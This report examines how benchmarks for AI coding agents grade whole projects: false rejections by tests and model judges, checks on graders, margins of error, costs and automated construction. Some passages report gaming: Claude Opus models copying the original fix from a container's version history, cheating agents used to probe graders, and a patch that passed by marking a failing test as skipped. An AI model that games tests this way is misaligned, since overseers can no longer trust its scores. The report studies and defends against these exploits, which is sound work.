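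FrontierCode tries to grade by this standard. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. They divided the criteria into blockers, which would stop them from accepting a change, and less important criteria such as style. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Tests check most of the behavior, and a language model judges qualities such as readability and consistency with the rest of the code.

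One task asks for a function that prints warnings and requires the program to use it for every warning. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the same output. The user sees the same text either way, but the solution fails a blocker. If a developer later changes the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line will go there.

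No test of the program's current behavior could detect this difference. The rejection is false only if the requirements leave out the maintainers' wish for code that is easy to change, and in an established project it is reasonable to count that wish as a requirement.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has 43% more blockers than its predecessor and adds an emphasis on what the company calls thoroughness. If a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related place, a thorough solution fixes both. When the benchmark was released in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the original project accepted, so the accepted changes often didn't meet the new standard.

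The question is harder to ask about a new project, which has no existing conventions for a maintainer to point to. The three to-do lists in React, Django and plain JavaScript would each look wrong to someone who maintains one of the others, but a customer might accept all three without looking at the code.

### Judges that are too strict

The main objection to model judges is that they misjudge correct code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) summarizes several earlier findings. One judge was too strict because it required error handling that the task didn't need. Others underestimated human-written Java and Python, or changed their verdicts because of surface features unrelated to correctness.

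RTLReview-Bench (Mahmud, 2026) tested how well twelve current language models review matched pairs of correct and faulty modules in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Simulations established which modules were correct. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones, depending on the model.

These are small pieces of chip design, so the rates don't transfer to whole applications. The range still matters, because two judges that catch bugs equally well could give the same set of correct programs scores of 98% and 41%. A benchmark that reports only how many faulty programs its judge catches would not show this difference.

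*Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes judges' decisions on code as sensitive to the prompt and format as well as the model. Scores from different judges therefore aren't comparable, as with Vibe Code Bench's evaluators. With tests, by contrast, anyone can rerun the same file and get the same verdict, at least if the program behaves consistently.

Bias is also harder to average out than random error. If a judge wrongly rejects one feature in ten at random, every system loses about the same share of its correct work, so with enough tasks the ranking is still right. But if the judge gives higher scores to code with many comments and explicit error handling, systems that write this way gain on every task, and adding tasks only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

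## Checking the grader itself

Adding tasks won't reveal a biased judge or an overly strict test, because a wrongly failed program looks just like a bad one in the results. Benchmark builders can find such mistakes by grading programs they already know to be right or wrong. There are five useful checks:

1. *The reference solution must pass.* If it fails, a test is broken, the environment lacks something, or the reference is wrong.
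2. *An empty or dummy program must fail.* If it passes, the tests check almost nothing.
3. *Copies of the reference with seeded faults must fail.* If one passes, the tests don't check the feature that the fault breaks.
4. *Several valid programs, written independently, must pass.* If one fails, the tests depend on details of the reference.
5. *People must read the failures.* They can notice that a test requires something the description never mentions.

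### Running the reference solution

An easy first check is to run the original library's tests on the library itself, in the container that will later grade the submissions. For *NL2Repo-Bench*, Ding and colleagues did this for each library and adjusted package versions, but never the library's own code, until every test passed.

In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran this check on someone else's benchmark, DeepSWE, which the startup Datacurve released in May 2026. It has 113 tasks, each a change to an open-source project. Running every reference solution took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar. At first all 113 failed because the test machine lacked a plugin. After Kim installed it, four still failed, even when run alone. Kim leaves open whether those tasks are broken, their tests are unreliable, or the environment has changed since Datacurve built it.

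A reference solution can also pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. Yang and colleagues keep only the ProgramBench tests that the original program passes consistently. Even so, the developer of a version for Harbor, a framework for running benchmarks, expects the original programs to average less than full marks, partly because some tests are unreliable. Repeated runs can't catch every such test. A correct program that fails a test one time in 50 will pass it five times in a row about 90% of the time. If ten of these tests remained in a task, a perfect copy of the program would fail at least one of them in about 18% of gradings, and so fail the task under an all-or-nothing rule.

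### Programs that ought to fail

Suppose a test for the command-line to-do list adds "buy milk", deletes it, and checks that "buy milk" is missing from the output. A program that never prints anything would pass this test. A better test adds two items, deletes one, and checks that the list shows only the other.

ProgramBench's linter flags tests like the weak one, whose checks are all negative. It also flags tests that look for text shorter than 15 characters, and tests that can't fail because they write the expected file themselves. Yang and colleagues measured the effect with a dummy program. It passed an average of 18.5% of a task's tests when the test-writing agent worked without these quality checks, and 3.7% when it had them. They then deleted the tests the dummy still passed, which affected 24 tasks.

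Real submissions usually have smaller faults than a dummy program does. Testers can imitate these faults by deliberately breaking a working program, a technique known as mutation testing. For the Django to-do list, they might make ten copies and break one thing in each. In one copy a deleted item returns after a reload, and in another the filter shows finished items instead of open ones. If the tests fail only eight of the copies, the testers know which two faults the tests miss and can add tests for them. This doesn't show whether the tests would catch faults that nobody thought to include.

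Some changes are not faults. If one copy stores the items in reverse order but the page sorts them before showing them, users see the same list as before, so the copy is valid and should pass. A tester who assumes that every altered copy is bad might tighten the tests until they reject it. No procedure can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so a person may have to look at the copies that pass.

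For Zero2Repo, Yang, Shi and colleagues had a strong coding agent solve each task. They then broke the passing program, replaced it with an empty or hollow one, or added a forbidden shortcut, and required every variant to score zero. Reviewers also examined the specification, the tests and the agent's run. The team fixed every problem and repeated the round until they found no new ones. Of the first 11 tasks, only one had no defects in its first round, and one needed four rounds. In one case, the tests accepted a program that broke a stated rule against input and output. In another, no test checked a rule about status codes.

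Shortcuts are harder to catch with tests because the resulting program may work perfectly. In one Zero2Repo task, the supplied tools included the original project, so a system could have looked up the right answers. ProgramBench's grader deletes any file identical to the original program before testing, so that a submission can't call a copy of it.

SWE-Bench Pro's containers included each project's full version history, including the original fix. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each took the answer from the environment in more than 12% of their reviewed runs. A copied fix passes any fair test of behavior, so a benchmark builder has to remove the answer or inspect how the system produced its solution. DeepSWE's containers omit the later history, and its version 1.1 adds safeguards, according to a talk summary by AI Engineer (2026).

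### Trying a second valid program

A grader that accepted only exact copies of the reference would correctly accept the reference and reject the dummy and every seeded fault, but it would also reject every other valid program. These three checks therefore provide almost no evidence about false rejection, because none of them includes a valid program written independently of the reference.

The pylint test that imports `get_annotation` would do well on these checks too, since it accepts the original fix and would probably fail many broken versions of it. Strict tests can even score better in seeded-fault testing, because a test that depends on more details will fail more of the altered copies. This may be why the SWE-ABS tests, written to catch bad patches, rejected correct ones in some tasks.

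Running the grader on a single alternative program does little to show whether it rejects valid work. Suppose a grader rejects 24% of valid programs. One valid alternative would pass 76% of the time, and three would all pass 44% of the time. It takes 11 to bring the chance of missing the problem below 5%, assuming they differ as much as real submissions do. Eleven programs written by one model probably share many design choices, and a model that has memorized the original may reproduce the names the tests require. Someone also has to confirm that each program is valid without relying on the grader, usually by using the program.

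Zero2Repo's validation rounds provide at least one such program for each task where the agent's solutions pass. The published results provide more, since 134 of the 306 runs solved their task. The failures are harder to interpret. Of the 121 submissions that failed some tests, 95 passed at least 90% and 23 at least 99%. On one task, GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode each passed 505 of 507 tests.

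If both failed the same two tests, they may have overlooked the same rule, or the documents may state it badly. Three other combinations solved the task, but they may have matched an unfair test by luck or from memory. Yang, Shi and colleagues attribute these near misses to missed rules, but they have not yet traced the failed tests to their causes. They plan to do so for the next release.

### Reading the failures

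Someone has to read the failed tests alongside the description to settle such cases. In NL2Repo-Bench, a senior engineer does this for every failed test from the trial runs. Zero2Repo reports one to two hours of human inspection per task. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, averaged three hours of human review per task and also had an agent try to cheat on every one. It still acknowledges possible flaws, as *Every benchmark is broken* notes.

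Reviewers who read only the failing programs will miss false acceptances, which are bad programs that pass. A full review would also include a sample of the passing programs.

### A second version of ProgramBench

Vetto tries to build these checks into every stage of making a task for *ProgramBench Vetted*, a separate set of 50 tasks based on the same principle as ProgramBench. Vetto audited the original benchmark and named four areas that needed more control: duplicated tests, environment quality, opportunities to exploit the grader, and fairness.

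Duplicate tests distort the pass rate, as in the earlier to-do application, where 90 of the 100 tests were for storing items. They don't affect an all-or-nothing verdict, because repeating a test doesn't change whether a program passes every test.

To get broad coverage without such repetition, Vetto has five models write tests in up to 15 independent attempts. It keeps the tests that the original program passes reliably and a dummy fails, then removes duplicates and tests that others already cover.

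"Judge" agents look for faults in a task, such as leaks of the original code or poor tests. "Doctor" agents repair what they can and return the task to the judge. If repairs keep failing, a person fixes the task, rejects it, or gives the doctor agent instructions. Other agents try to earn a high score by cheating. People settle unclear cases and make the final decision on every task.

Human review is valuable here because agents may all miss the same problem. For example, any agent that can read the source code might consider an undocumented command such as seqtk's `kfreq` easy to find.

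The four benchmarks concentrate on different checks:

| Benchmark | Must pass | Must fail | Further review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | the original, several times | a dummy program | linter for weak tests; audit for behavior that systems couldn't discover |
| Zero2Repo | the original, adapted to the new names | empty and hollow projects, seeded faults, forbidden shortcuts | review of an agent's run in each round; inspection by an author |
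| NL2Repo-Bench | the original library | none described | a senior engineer reads the failures from trial runs |
| ProgramBench Vetted | the original | a dummy program | judge agents; agents that try to cheat; people for unclear cases |

None of the four includes independently written valid programs in its requirements for releasing a task. Zero2Repo and NL2Repo-Bench come closest because they examine what coding agents build from the documents alone.

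### Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In a May 2026 audit, Datacurve measured how often the graders of SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE were wrong, using 30 random tasks from each benchmark. Ten model configurations attempted each task three times, and a language model judged whether each solution solved the problem. This design gives 900 runs per benchmark, although Vaughan (2026) reports 735 judged runs.

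| | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions rejected | 24% | 1.1% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 8.5% | 0.3% |

On its own site, Datacurve rounds the first column to 25% and 8%. In one of the false rejections, the original developers changed a private helper function. The system being graded put the same logic directly where it was needed, and it failed because the test imported something that existed only in the developers' version.

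DeepSWE's tests avoid this by design. Epoch AI describes them as hand-written programs that check observable behavior. The tasks are also new, so a model can't have memorized the project's own fix.

Datacurve was auditing a rival to its own product, DeepSWE, and low error rates for DeepSWE help promote it. But Datacurve published the tasks, the test harness and the records of the runs, so others can check its work, as Kim did. Kim also criticized Datacurve's claim that its simple agent program does as well as each company's own. Datacurve tested this on ten tasks with one run each, too few to tell a real difference from chance.

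Another weakness is that the judge was a model, not a group of people. Among solutions the tests rejected, the audit overcounts false rejections when the judge approves a bad solution and undercounts them when it condemns a good one. The DeepSWE results offer some reassurance, since a judge that made many random mistakes would have disagreed with DeepSWE's tests much more often than this one did. But DeepSWE's solutions may have been easier for it to judge, because the same company wrote the tasks and set up the judge.

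The 900 runs are also a smaller sample than they appear, because they cover only 30 sets of tests per benchmark. One set that rejects every valid solution can produce up to 30 wrong verdicts, or 3.3% of the total. A random sample of 30 DeepSWE tasks would have about a 71% chance of including at least one of the four whose reference solutions failed for Kim. Possible explanations for Datacurve's 1.1% are that its sample missed those four tasks, that few systems solved them, or that they broke later.

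The high rate for SWE-Bench Pro is more credible because other reviewers also found many faulty tasks. OpenAI, for example, estimated that about 30% were broken. But those reviewers counted tasks, while Datacurve counted runs, so its exact figure of 24% still needs an independent check.

### How grading errors change a score

VentureBeat writes that SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. The effect on a benchmark score depends on what these percentages are shares of. VentureBeat seems to mean 24% of the correct solutions and 8.5% of the wrong ones, which is also what Vaughan's labels, "false-negative rate" and "false-positive rate", normally mean.

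But VentureBeat also reports wrong verdicts on about a third of the reviewed runs. If the two rates, 24% and 8.5%, were shares of separate groups, the overall error rate would be a weighted average of them and could not exceed 24%. Their sum is about a third, so either both are shares of all runs or someone added them by mistake.

Take the more usual meaning first. Let $t$ be the true share of submissions that are valid, $r$ the share of valid submissions that the grader rejects, and $a$ the share of invalid ones that it accepts. The observed score $s$ consists of the valid submissions that survive and the invalid ones that slip through:

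$$s = t(1 - r) + (1 - t)a$$

With Datacurve's figures, the scores would change as follows:

| True score | Observed with SWE-Bench Pro's rates | Observed with DeepSWE's rates |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76.0% | 98.9% |
| 80% | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| 50% | 42.3% | 49.6% |
| 0% | 8.5% | 0.3% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, a 30-point gap between two systems, 80% against 50%, shrinks to about 20 points. Subtracting one system's formula from the other's shows why:

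$$s_1 - s_2 = (t_1 - t_2)(1 - r - a)$$

The two kinds of error move the score in opposite directions, but their effects on the gaps add up, and every gap shrinks by the same factor, here 0.675.

If the rates are instead shares of all runs, the compression is worse. Suppose the ten configurations averaged 50% on the sampled tasks. Their true average would be 65.5%, because the grader wrongly failed 24% of runs and wrongly passed 8.5%. It would have rejected about 37% of the valid solutions and accepted about 25% of the invalid ones, so a 30-point gap would shrink to less than 12 points.

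This could explain part of a contrast that Datacurve emphasizes: in May 2026, the leading models were within about 30 points of one another on SWE-Bench Pro but spread over 70 points on DeepSWE. Under the milder reading, grading errors would shrink a 70-point spread to 47 points (70 × 0.675), which would account for about 23 points of the 40-point difference. The rest would come from the tasks, since DeepSWE's reference solutions add an average of 668 lines, compared with 120 for SWE-Bench Pro.

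Rearranging the formula gives a true score from an observed one, but only if the error rates are right for the system being graded. Correcting the best models' 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro with Datacurve's rates gives a true score of 106%, which is impossible. The grader must therefore have rejected a smaller share of those models' valid solutions than Datacurve's rates imply. The models may have been better at guessing the expected names, or may have remembered or copied the original fixes.

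A grader can also rank systems in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. Suppose system A actually solves 75% of the tasks and system B solves 70%, and the grader accepts 8.5% of the wrong solutions from both. If B has memorized more of the original projects, and the grader therefore rejects only 10% of B's valid solutions but 24% of A's, A scores 59.1% and B scores 65.6%.

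## Benchmark size, cost and the uncertainty of a score

A benchmark with only a few projects gives an imprecise score even if its grader makes no mistakes. Most project-level benchmarks are small because each task needs a description, a working environment and a grader, and checking for grading errors can take a person hours per task.

The table below lists 13 benchmarks by size. Liu and colleagues collected the figures for the five oldest when they built ProjectEval. One of the five, CASSD, is a 2024 set of small projects, about 240 lines each, that people grade with a checklist.

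| Benchmark | Tasks | How it grades | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRDD (2024) | 1,200 | a model rates the result | little, since construction was automatic |
| ProgramBench (2026) | 200 | tests that agents wrote by running the original | a review of the finished tasks |
| NL2Repo-Pro (2026) | 150 | tests | unknown |
| NL2Repo-Bench (2025) | 104 | the original projects' tests | annotators write each description; an engineer reads trial failures |
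| CASSD (2024) | 72 | people with a checklist | repeated for every system |
| SoftwareDev (2024) | 70 | no grader | writing the descriptions |
| E2EDevBench (2025) | 50 | migrated tests and a model judge | correcting the requirements |
| MirrorCode (2026) | 25 | exact comparison with the original's output | choosing the programs |
| DevBench (2024) | 22 | tests inside each project, and a model judge | selecting and preparing each project |
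| ProjectEval (2025) | 20 | scripts that imitate a user | $420 of outside review |
| Zero2Repo (2026) | 17 | rewritten tests, all of which must pass | one to two hours of inspection per task |
| ViBench 2.0 (2026) | 17 | a browser agent with test plans | unknown |
| ProjectDev (2024) | 14 | people with a checklist | repeated for every system |

SRDD has six times as many tasks as any other benchmark here, and its grader is a language model that gives ratings. In ProgramBench, the next largest, agents wrote about 80% of the tests. Benchmarks with graders that people wrote or closely checked usually have 50 tasks or fewer. NL2Repo-Bench is larger because the original developers had already written its tests, but annotators then had to describe every function that those tests use.

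Grading by checklist reduces the work of building a benchmark but adds work for every system graded. CASSD has 378 checks, about five per project, and a person has to make all of them for each system, so comparing 13 systems takes nearly 5,000 checks.

Reusing existing tests can produce much larger sets. LEGO-REPO, the collection of Python packages in *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives*, has 522 tasks. Its developers started with 1,309 repositories, kept 573 after screening out cases such as packages without a working test suite, and later removed another 51. Half of the packages have at least 4,180 GitHub stars, so models have probably seen many of them in training. Vetto, which adds checks to ProgramBench's kind of task, has only 50 tasks, compared with ProgramBench's 200.

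### What it costs to build a benchmark

Language models have made it cheap to draft a benchmark, but checking the draft still costs much more. Liu and colleagues paid $2.95 for the GPT-4o calls that drafted ProjectEval's checklists, tests and reference programs. They paid an outside company $420 to review the results, about 140 times as much. The review cost $21 per project, or about $1.50 per test, which probably doesn't include the researchers' own time.

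Zero2Repo automates more of the work, and the validation rounds for new tasks now run without people. An author still spends one to two hours inspecting each task, or 17 to 34 hours for the current release. Inspecting 200 tasks would take 200 to 400 hours, or five to ten working weeks for one person. At the 40 hours per task that FrontierCode's maintainers spent, 200 tasks would take one person about four years.

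Yang and colleagues built ProgramBench with a limit of $3 in model calls for each of the agent's three construction runs per task, so generating the whole benchmark cost at most $1,800. Compiling was usually the most expensive step, because the agent had to find and install missing dependencies.

Reviewing each of ProgramBench's 248,853 tests for one minute would take a person about two working years. Yang and colleagues therefore relied on automatic filters and audits aimed at particular faults, which makes it easier to miss a problem like seqtk's undocumented subcommand.

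### What it costs to run one

One round of ProjectEval cost $5.60 with GPT-4o, or 28 cents per project, because the model wrote each project in a single answer. Coding agents make many calls per project, and their costs vary enormously:

| Benchmark | Model calls per task | One round of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ProjectEval, GPT-4o | $0.28 | $5.60 |
| Zero2Repo, 18 configurations | $0.20 to $11.51 | $3.36 to $195.69 |
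| ProgramBench, nine models | $0.03 to $27.09 | $6 to $5,418 |
| Vibe Code Bench, Claude Fable 5.2 | $22.13 | about $2,200 for 100 applications |

The Vibe Code Bench figure comes from Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), where Claude Fable 5.2 took about 35 minutes per application and led with 83.52% on December 3. The model scored 93.77% in November, about ten points higher. The two scores probably come from different versions of the benchmark or different agent programs.

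Spending more didn't reliably produce better results. On ProgramBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Claude Opus 4.7 and cost seven times as much per task, mainly because it made five times as many calls. On Zero2Repo, Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode solved 14 tasks for $195.69, while GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved 15 for $80.57. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved seven for $3.36.

Running all 18 Zero2Repo configurations cost about $1,100 in total. If the authors' time is worth $50 an hour, inspecting the tasks cost between $850 and $1,700, so building the benchmark cost about as much as running it.

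For very large programs, running costs are the main expense. In MirrorCode, Claude Opus 4.7's 14-hour run on gotree cost $251, and a 19-day run on one of the largest programs cost $2,600. Epoch AI notes that many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, even for tasks that would take a person weeks. A system that reaches the limit before finishing gets the same score as one that can't do the task.

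On the current MirrorCode leaderboard, each model makes three attempts at each of 30 tasks, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. If an average attempt cost as much as the gotree run, testing one model would cost about $22,600. Newer models can cost more or less than older ones. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Claude Opus 4.1.

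### How precise a score from 20 tasks can be

A benchmark score is normally meant to say something about similar projects outside the benchmark. If the tasks were a random sample of such projects, and each one either passed or failed, the usual 95% margin of error would be

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the score and $n$ the number of tasks. With 20 tasks and a score of 50%, this is $1.96 \times \sqrt{0.25/20}$, or about 22 percentage points. The system might solve anywhere from 28% to 72% of similar projects. With 200 tasks the margin is 7 points.

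| Tasks | Margin at a score of 50% |
|---|---|
| 17 (Zero2Repo, ViBench 2.0) | 24 points |
| 20 (ProjectEval) | 22 points |
| 50 (E2EDevBench) | 14 points |
| 104 (NL2Repo-Bench) | 10 points |
| 200 (ProgramBench) | 7 points |
| 522 (LEGO-REPO) | 4 points |

A benchmark needs four times as many tasks to halve its margin of error. Yang, Shi and colleagues plan to extend Zero2Repo to between 30 and 50 tasks, which would reduce its margin from 24 points to 18 with 30 tasks or 14 with 50.

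The formula works poorly for small samples with very high or low scores. For the best Zero2Repo result, 15 of 17, it gives a range from 73% to an impossible 104%. Wilson's method, which suits small samples better, gives 66% to 97%. That range still assumes a random sample, but most of Zero2Repo's projects are well known, so it understates the uncertainty about performance on obscure software.

A comparison between two systems can be more precise than their separate scores, because both attempt the same tasks and only the tasks where their results differ matter. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 Zero2Repo tasks in Codex and 12 in OpenCode, with four solved only in Codex and one only in OpenCode. If each of these five tasks had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 37.5% of the time, so the three-task difference could easily be chance. For a difference to be significant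 at the usual 5% level, one system would have to solve at least six tasks that the other missed, and more if the other solved any that it missed.

The first and second entries on the leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode, are even harder to separate. Their results differ on only one task, where Opus passed 387 of 388 tests, so their order depends on one of the benchmark's 5,791 tests.

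### Why 284 tests are not 284 observations

ProjectEval's 284 tests come from only 20 projects, and the tests for one project tend to pass or fail together. A missing `manage.py`, or an early failure in one of the benchmark's chains of tests, can fail many of them at once. Treating the tests as independent would therefore understate the uncertainty, giving a margin of about 6 points at a score of 50%, compared with 22 for 20 independent results.

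The loss of information depends on how strongly results within a project are correlated. Let each project have $m$ tests, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one test's result, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two tests of the same project. The variance of the sum of one project's results has $m$ terms of $\sigma^2$, one per test, and $m(m-1)$ terms of $\rho\sigma^2$, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the project's average:

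$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\bigl(1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr)$$

Independent tests would give just $\sigma^2/m$, so the correlation multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. A set of $n$ clustered tests is therefore worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. ProjectEval has 284 tests and an average of 14.2 per project. At a correlation of 0.5, its effective size is $284 / (1 + 13.2 \times 0.5)$, or about 37.

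| Correlation within a project | Effective number of tests | Margin at a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 284 | 6 points |
| 0.1 | 122 | 9 points |
| 0.5 | 37 | 16 points |
| 1 | 20 | 22 points |

Liu and colleagues didn't measure the correlation between test results, but it was probably high, since they describe the closed models' scores, mostly below 10%, as equivalent to almost full marks on one or two simple projects. GPT-4o's score of 16% with the short prompt would have a margin of error of 4 points if the tests were independent and 12 points if their correlation were 0.5.

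Adding more tests per project soon adds little precision to the score. As $m$ grows, the effective size approaches the number of projects divided by the correlation, which at 0.5 is two observations per project. At that correlation, the 10,131 steps in *Vibe Code Bench* are equivalent to about 198 independent ones, and ProgramBench's 248,853 tests to about 400. The extra tests are still useful for finding faults in each program.

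Pooling all the tests would also give some projects far more weight than others. Two ProgramBench programs, the data tool miller and the PHP interpreter, have more than 14,000 tests each. Together they account for over 11% of the tests but only 1% of the tasks. Yang and colleagues avoid this by computing a pass rate for each task. Lyu and colleagues left both programs out of their set of 16 hard ProgramBench tasks.

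The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs. Suppose a benchmark has 20 tasks, and a system has a 90% chance of solving each of ten and a 10% chance of solving each of the others. The results of two runs on the same task then have a correlation of 0.64. Running the benchmark five times gives 100 results, but they give only as much information as 28 independent ones, so the margin of error falls from 22 points for a single run to 18.5. Running 100 different tasks once would take the same number of model calls and reduce the margin to 10 points.

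Each model on the MirrorCode leaderboard makes 90 attempts across 15 programs. Epoch AI averages the attempts for each program, then computes the standard error from the 15 averages. Treating the 90 attempts as independent would make the error bars too narrow.

### Near misses under an all-or-nothing rule

Benchmark builders also have to choose between scoring each run as pass or fail and scoring it by the share of tests it passes, and this choice can change a score by more than its margin of error. Of the 121 fully tested runs that failed in Zero2Repo, 95 passed at least 90% of the hidden tests, including 80 that passed at least 95%, and only three passed less than half.

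Averaging the published pass rates over the 17 tasks shows how different the two measures can look:

| Configuration | Tasks solved, of 17 | Average test pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 15 | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 14 | 99.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 12 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 11 | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Code | 10 | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, OpenCode | 9 | 99.1% |
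| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 9 | 91.2% |

The first six configurations are within one point of each other on the pass rate, but the number of tasks they solved ranges from nine to 15. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved nine each. On two of the tasks it didn't solve, GPT-6 Sol passed only 30% and 47% of the tests, while Sonnet passed at least 92% on every task. A customer would probably much prefer Sonnet's failures, but the two get the same all-or-nothing score.

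Strict scoring is most useful when the systems are strong. In Catasta's results for ViBench 2.0, for example, models that passed nearly all the test plans still delivered many faulty products. Strict scoring may not distinguish weaker systems at all. In Wang and colleagues' *CodeTeam* experiments, it would have given all seven workflows a score of zero on NL2Repo-Bench, although their pass rates ranged from 33% to 48%.

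Stronger models have since made strict scores on NL2Repo-Bench more informative. *E2E-SWE* (2026), which introduces another benchmark of whole codebases, reports one run of 13 models on all 104 NL2Repo-Bench tasks. Claude Opus 5 fully solved 23 tasks (22.1%) and Claude Fable 5 solved 20. The other 11 models solved between eight and 15, and many were only one or two tasks apart. At a score of about 11%, the margin for 104 tasks is six points, so the order of these 11 models could easily change with a different set of libraries.

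*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists scores on the same benchmark of 75.3 for Claude Opus 5, 56.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45.1 for GPT-5.5 and 33.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are probably average test pass rates, the benchmark's usual measure. The settings also differ from those in *E2E-SWE*, but most of the gap between 75.3 and 22.1 for Claude Opus 5 is probably due to libraries that pass all but a few tests.

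An all-or-nothing score also treats a program with one fault like a run that produced no program. In Zero2Repo, 51 failed runs never got a complete test result. Of these, 28 reached the two-hour limit, 19 ended without a submission, three reached a token limit, and one had its tests interrupted. Ten of Qwen3.8 Max's 11 failures came from the time limit, so its score of 35% measures its speed as well as its ability, and a longer limit might have raised it considerably. Counting these runs as 0% in an average pass rate would have the same problem, so a benchmark needs to report them separately.

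### Automating the construction

If agents could build reliable tasks on their own, benchmarks could be much larger. In *BenchMeUp*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) tried this for four kinds of software task: repairing bugs, writing tests that reproduce reported issues, choosing compiler settings, and fixing warnings from a code checker.

A researcher first writes a specification of the benchmark, which took about 1,300 words on average. The system then works in four phases:

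1. A language model turns the specification into search rules and a construction plan, and a second model reviews both. For example, the rules turn "popular" into at least 100 GitHub stars, so that all agents select by the same standard.
2. Several agents search public sources for candidates.
3. Other agents build a task from each candidate. After each stage, the system reruns their scripts in a fresh container and returns any failures to them.
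4. The system packages the finished tasks so that all of them accept the same commands.

With a target of 200 tasks, the agents tried 332 candidates and built 198 tasks, for an average of $0.79 and 36 minutes each. At first, 108 of the 198 tasks failed at least one rerun, usually because a build depended on something left over in the agent's container. Bouzenia and Pradel then checked every task against its source, the specification and the expected outcome, and 180 (91%) met all their criteria. When they gave the same specifications to Codex without this procedure, it delivered 200 tasks for $0.07 each, but only 10 met the criteria.

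Bouzenia and Pradel also inspected 40 tasks by hand. Three were invalid, including one whose test checked a helper function unrelated to the reported issue. In six, the command that gives the final verdict missed special cases. One such command accepted a patch that marked the failing test as skipped.

Generating 200 tasks at $0.79 each costs about $160, and reviewing them at ProjectEval's $21 per project would cost $4,200. Without the review, about 18 faulty tasks would remain in the set if the 9% failure rate held, and nobody would know which ones. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, built tasks in about a third of the time and succeeded with 40 candidates that the cheaper model had dropped, but it cost about $10 per task and didn't remove this problem. Bouzenia and Pradel still recommend inspecting a sample before using a benchmark.

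Whole-project generation tasks would be harder to create automatically. In all four of BenchMeUp's task types, the source material or a tool supplies a simple test of success: a failing test passes, a program's output stays the same, or a warning disappears. A whole-project task also needs a complete statement of the requirements and tests that accept correct designs nobody has written yet. Bouzenia and Pradel tested the commands that decide whether a submission passes on the developers' fixes and on deliberately wrong submissions, but not on independently written correct ones, so their results don't show how often those commands reject valid work.

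Maintenance adds to the cost. Seven of BenchMeUp's 196 packaged tasks were already unusable when Bouzenia and Pradel ran existing tools on them, in some cases because an outside dependency had changed. Yang, Shi and colleagues plan to keep replacing Zero2Repo's tasks with recently published projects that models are less likely to have seen in training, and each new task will need inspection.
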